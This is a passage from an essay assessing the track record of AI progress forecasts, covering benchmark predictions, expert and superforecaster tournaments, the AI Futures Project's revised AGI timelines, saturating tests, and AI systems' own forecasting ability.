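| OSWorld (using a computer), 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
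| FrontierMath (hard mathematics), 2025 | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |

The forecasts for 2025 were clearly better than the one for 2022, and the errors no longer all went in the same direction. This is the most encouraging evidence in the record, but it is thin. The 2025 group consisted largely of people who follow AI closely and expect it to advance fast, so they may have done well because progress that year happened to be fast. "No change" is also a very weak baseline when scores rise this quickly. Epoch AI thinks that forecasters underestimated scores on Cybench partly because they did not extrapolate the existing trend.

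The same people did worse on questions outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but the threefold growth that the bolder forecasters assumed would have raised even the correct figure, $6.4 billion, to only $19 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem. About 0.6% did, and a forecast of no change would have been much closer.

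By contrast, scores fell between two earlier tournaments on Metaculus. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored forecasts on 69 questions from a tournament that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. The average log score was 0.70, where zero is no better than spreading the probability evenly over all possible answers. The average was 1.77 in a slightly older tournament and 2.17 for all comparable questions on the site. The older tournament had only 11 comparable questions, and they may have been easier. Prieto also found that forecasters had underestimated test scores but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers.

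### Experts, superforecasters and trend lines

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to improve predictions, ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants included experts in each subject and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on general questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been settled by 2025.

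| What AI systems achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. But the superforecasters were not cautious about every technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram by 2024, and it cost $7.50. The experts were even more optimistic.

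Across all the settled questions, individual forecasters did not beat a prediction of "no change" or a simple extrapolation of the trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend extrapolation. The Institute explains that simple rules did well because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen. On the AI questions, however, predicting "no change" would have done very badly.

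Short-range accuracy does not yet indicate whose long-range forecasts to trust. The Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the risk of human extinction. In the 2025 survey, people who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate over one year as those who expected it later.

### Asking researchers again

Since 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues have surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences, asking when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, the combined answers of 352 researchers implied a 50% chance by 2061. In the 2022 survey, the year for a 50% chance was 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, it was 2047, based on a survey of 2,778 researchers.

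Nobody can score those dates yet, and they depend heavily on the wording. In the 2023 survey, the date was 2116 when the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task. The researchers' predictions of narrower achievements are easier to check. In 2016 they expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition by about 2050. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that its system had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best human had scored 90. But the researchers overestimated progress on folding laundry, which they expected robots to do as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022.

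The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a fixed panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. It plans to continue for three years, which could produce something close to the missing record. In its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems chosen in 2000. One of these, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved in November 2026 with a proof made using AI. If the chance were the same each year, 60% over fifteen years would imply about 6% in the first year, so a solution this early was a large surprise, though the median expert had correctly judged a solution by 2040 more likely than not.

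Experts and superforecasters have come to expect faster AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares how 264 people rated AI's likely impact by 2040 when asked in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. On the scale they used, 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' median forecast was that AI would succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks in 2028, two years earlier than the experts' median. Superforecasters had been the more sceptical group in 2022, so they seem to have learned from their mistakes.

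Even so, the panel's next checkable forecast was probably too low. In April and May 2026 the median expert predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The forecast was also slightly below METR's average trend since 2019, a doubling every 196 days, which would have raised the horizon from 1.5 hours to 3.7 by the end of December. The faster trend since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, would have raised it to 5.8 hours. The comparison with these trends is rough because METR calculated them for 50% success.

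Some of the panel's questions will be hard to score however long the panel runs. One is whether more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, so any answer is partly a prediction about the panelists. The Institute corrected its launch report, *Introducing LEAP*, after critics noticed an error involving another question of this kind.

Overall, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's test scores, its performance in mathematics and, more recently, its revenue. They have tended to overestimate research output, the growth of computing power and public concern. Later rounds of forecasts were more accurate on test scores one year ahead, but forecasters who corrected their error on one quantity often repeated it on another.

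### The changing dates of the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project has published its forecasts in unusual detail. Its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) treated 2027 as the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the authors' median dates, by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the story as a fast scenario, at roughly the 80th percentile of speed.

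The table shows the median forecasts of two of the authors. Most figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Reasons for changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | |
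| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | Lifland had badly underestimated MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Lifland cites faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | New models of the time to AGI |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Slower progress than in the scenario, and a revised model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons, and better coding agents |

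Lifland's median forecast for AGI moved earlier with every revision from 2021 to April 2025, by 29 years in total. The definition of AGI varied in the earlier years, so small differences mean little. However, a forecaster who uses all the available evidence should be as likely to move a forecast later as earlier. The consistent direction of the revisions suggests that Lifland was learning, but too slowly.

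After that the dates moved later and then earlier again, which might be a sign of instability. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised a test for this. If a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with the evidence, then on average

Σ(change in probability)² = *p*(1 − *p*) at the start − *p*(1 − *p*) at the end

The right-hand side is how much the forecaster's uncertainty has fallen. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by the end of 2027 a 50% chance in 2024, 20% in January 2026 and 50% again in November 2026. The left-hand side is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, and the right-hand side is zero because the forecaster is as uncertain at the end as at the start. The 20% figure is invented, though the path resembles Kokotajlo's. Misleading evidence can cause one such reversal, so the test needs many questions to show that a forecaster overreacts.

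The reasons for each change are more informative than its size. Some revisions corrected mistakes. In 2025 the blogger titotal challenged the calculations behind the scenario in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, and Lifland accepted some of the points and promised to change the write-up. Such corrections have lasting value, much like corrections to a weather model.

Other revisions depended on a few numbers that are hard to know. In April 2026 Kokotajlo shortened the assumed doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon he thought necessary to automate a company's programming from three years of human work to one. Starting from 1.5 hours and counting 2,000 working hours in a year, the old numbers require 12 doublings over 5.5 years, and the new ones require about 10.4 doublings over 3.5 years. The shorter doubling time, which new data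 supported, accounts for about a year and a half of the difference. The rest comes from the lower threshold, which he chose because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The group's full model also lets growth speed up, which makes the forecast date even more sensitive to such choices.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that this method had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to automated programming, or whether any does. They added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and their dates became only slightly earlier.

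Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic's acceleration. They calculate from the report that AI alone had raised the company's pace to 1.7 times its historical level. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the authors now think that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

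In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the forecast date for the automation of programming three to five years later, largely because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. Eleven months later, METR's evidence on this speedup led them to move the date earlier again. Their theory of AI progress had not become much more certain in between, and they say they could not reach strong conclusions about why the model had failed.

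Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people have put too much weight on METR's report. Anthropic's researchers reported in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. OpenAI asked its researchers a more careful question, which was how much computing power or staff they would give up to keep the latest AI. Tadepalli calculates that their answers imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks in *Quickly, There's No Time* that earlier dates are justified, but that much of the evidence was public months before, so many people were correcting an earlier failure to update. Both criticisms could be right, since someone can ignore weak evidence for months and then overreact to a striking report.

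The group's short-range predictions are a better test of its accuracy than its dates for AGI are. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with events and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. By July they had raised this estimate to about 75%. The best SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%, while OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion. But the group estimated that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario in November 2026.

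Data from inside the companies give a very different comparison. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the task lengths in *AI 2027* are more than 100 times as long as the tasks AI completes with 80% success in real work at OpenAI and Google. Whether the scenario was too fast or too slow therefore depends on what one measures.

### Tests that wear out

AI forecasters have no lasting target like the meteorologists' pressure surface, and have to change what they predict whenever a test wears out.

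FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of especially hard mathematics problems, is an extreme case. The best score was about 5% when the tier was new, in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Epoch had revised the problems in the meantime, so the two scores are not from exactly the same test.

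The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects as well as a professional. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, in *Remote Labor Index*, with a best score of 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. On the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its index, *z*, the best system's ability relative to the test's difficulty, rose from −3.7 to −0.4 in about 13 months. At the same rate, the score would reach about 95% in another 13 months, and the test would have been useful for a little over two years.

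The curve also makes errors on different tests hard to compare. Raising a score from 50% to 60% takes an increase in *z* of 0.4, while raising it from 90% to 97% takes 1.3. A forecaster who misses by seven percentage points near the top of the scale may have misjudged progress more than one who misses by ten in the middle.

According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that this programming test had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the checks OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The 2025 score, forecast at 88%, therefore depended partly on these faults.

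Some forecasting questions are hard to score as written. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could manipulate people, but the company dropped that category in April. Epoch AI scored RE-Bench with results for only five of its seven tasks. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster's review of ten predictions, describes one about mathematics that seemed clearly settled but turned out to be ambiguous on closer inspection.

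Combining many tests into one index, as Epoch AI does, helps extend the record. Forecasters could also ask more often about revenue, electricity use or employment, whose units stay the same over time. Those quantities matter more directly to most people, but the 2025 survey suggests they are harder to predict than test scores. Epoch AI thinks one reason is a lack of good data to extrapolate.

### Better forecasting without equations

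The strongest evidence that forecasting can improve without governing equations comes from politics and current affairs. From 2011 to 2015 the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, competed in a tournament run by a research agency of the US intelligence services. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections and wars, usually less than a year ahead.

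The project found that less than an hour of training, for example on how to start from the frequency of similar past events, improved accuracy by 6–11% in each of the four years. The organisers also put the best 2% of participants into teams of superforecasters, most of whom continued to forecast well in later years. By Tetlock's account, the project's combined forecasts beat a control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

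Much of this gain came from pooling. Suppose that two people give an event a 60% and an 80% chance, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, or 0.10 on average, while the average forecast of 70% has a squared error of only 0.09. The project then often moved the pooled probability away from 50%, with a formula such as

*p*′ = *p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*)

With *a* = 2, a pooled forecast of 70% becomes 84%. This adjustment makes sense when each person has different evidence, because the group then knows more than any one member.

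Pooling helps much less when all the forecasters err in the same direction. If the same two people say 5% and 25%, and the event happens, pooling reduces the average squared error only from 0.73 to 0.72. Moving the pooled forecast further from 50% would increase the error. The superforecasters of 2022 made this kind of shared mistake when they gave an average probability of 9.7% to what AI went on to achieve.

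Language models now make forecasts too, and *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced ForecastBench, which tests them on a regularly refreshed set of 1,000 questions. Nobody knows the answers when the models submit their forecasts, so the models cannot have learned them in training. Refreshing the questions also prevents the test from becoming less useful over time, which happens with a fixed set of problems.

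In summer 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, which often require judgement about one-off events. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

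The Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for this comparison in 2024, and it uses statistics to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment, which employs many superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that ten professionals from Metaculus beat the best AI systems in a live contest in spring 2026, in which they answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus's overview of the evidence, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), places AI systems above the general public and below the best humans. AI systems have clearly improved a great deal, but they have not been shown to match the best human forecasters.

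It is less clear how much of this skill carries over to questions about AI. Neither contest is mainly about AI, and ForecastBench draws many of its questions from economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict, where long histories make past frequencies a good guide. In 2022, superforecasters did worse on AI questions than people who knew the subject. Habits the Good Judgment Project taught, such as starting from past frequencies, can mislead when the latest change of method has no close precedent. Other habits, such as giving wide ranges, revising often and keeping score, should carry over better. Steinhardt credits calibration practice for a forecast of MATH scores that allowed for higher results than the experts' forecasts did.

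AI progress remains hard to forecast, and predictions of when AI will match the best human forecasters are a small example. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) cites a 2025 podcast in which Nate Silver expected this to take 10–15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen expected 1–2. Silver's estimate already looks much too long, even on Metaculus's less favourable results.
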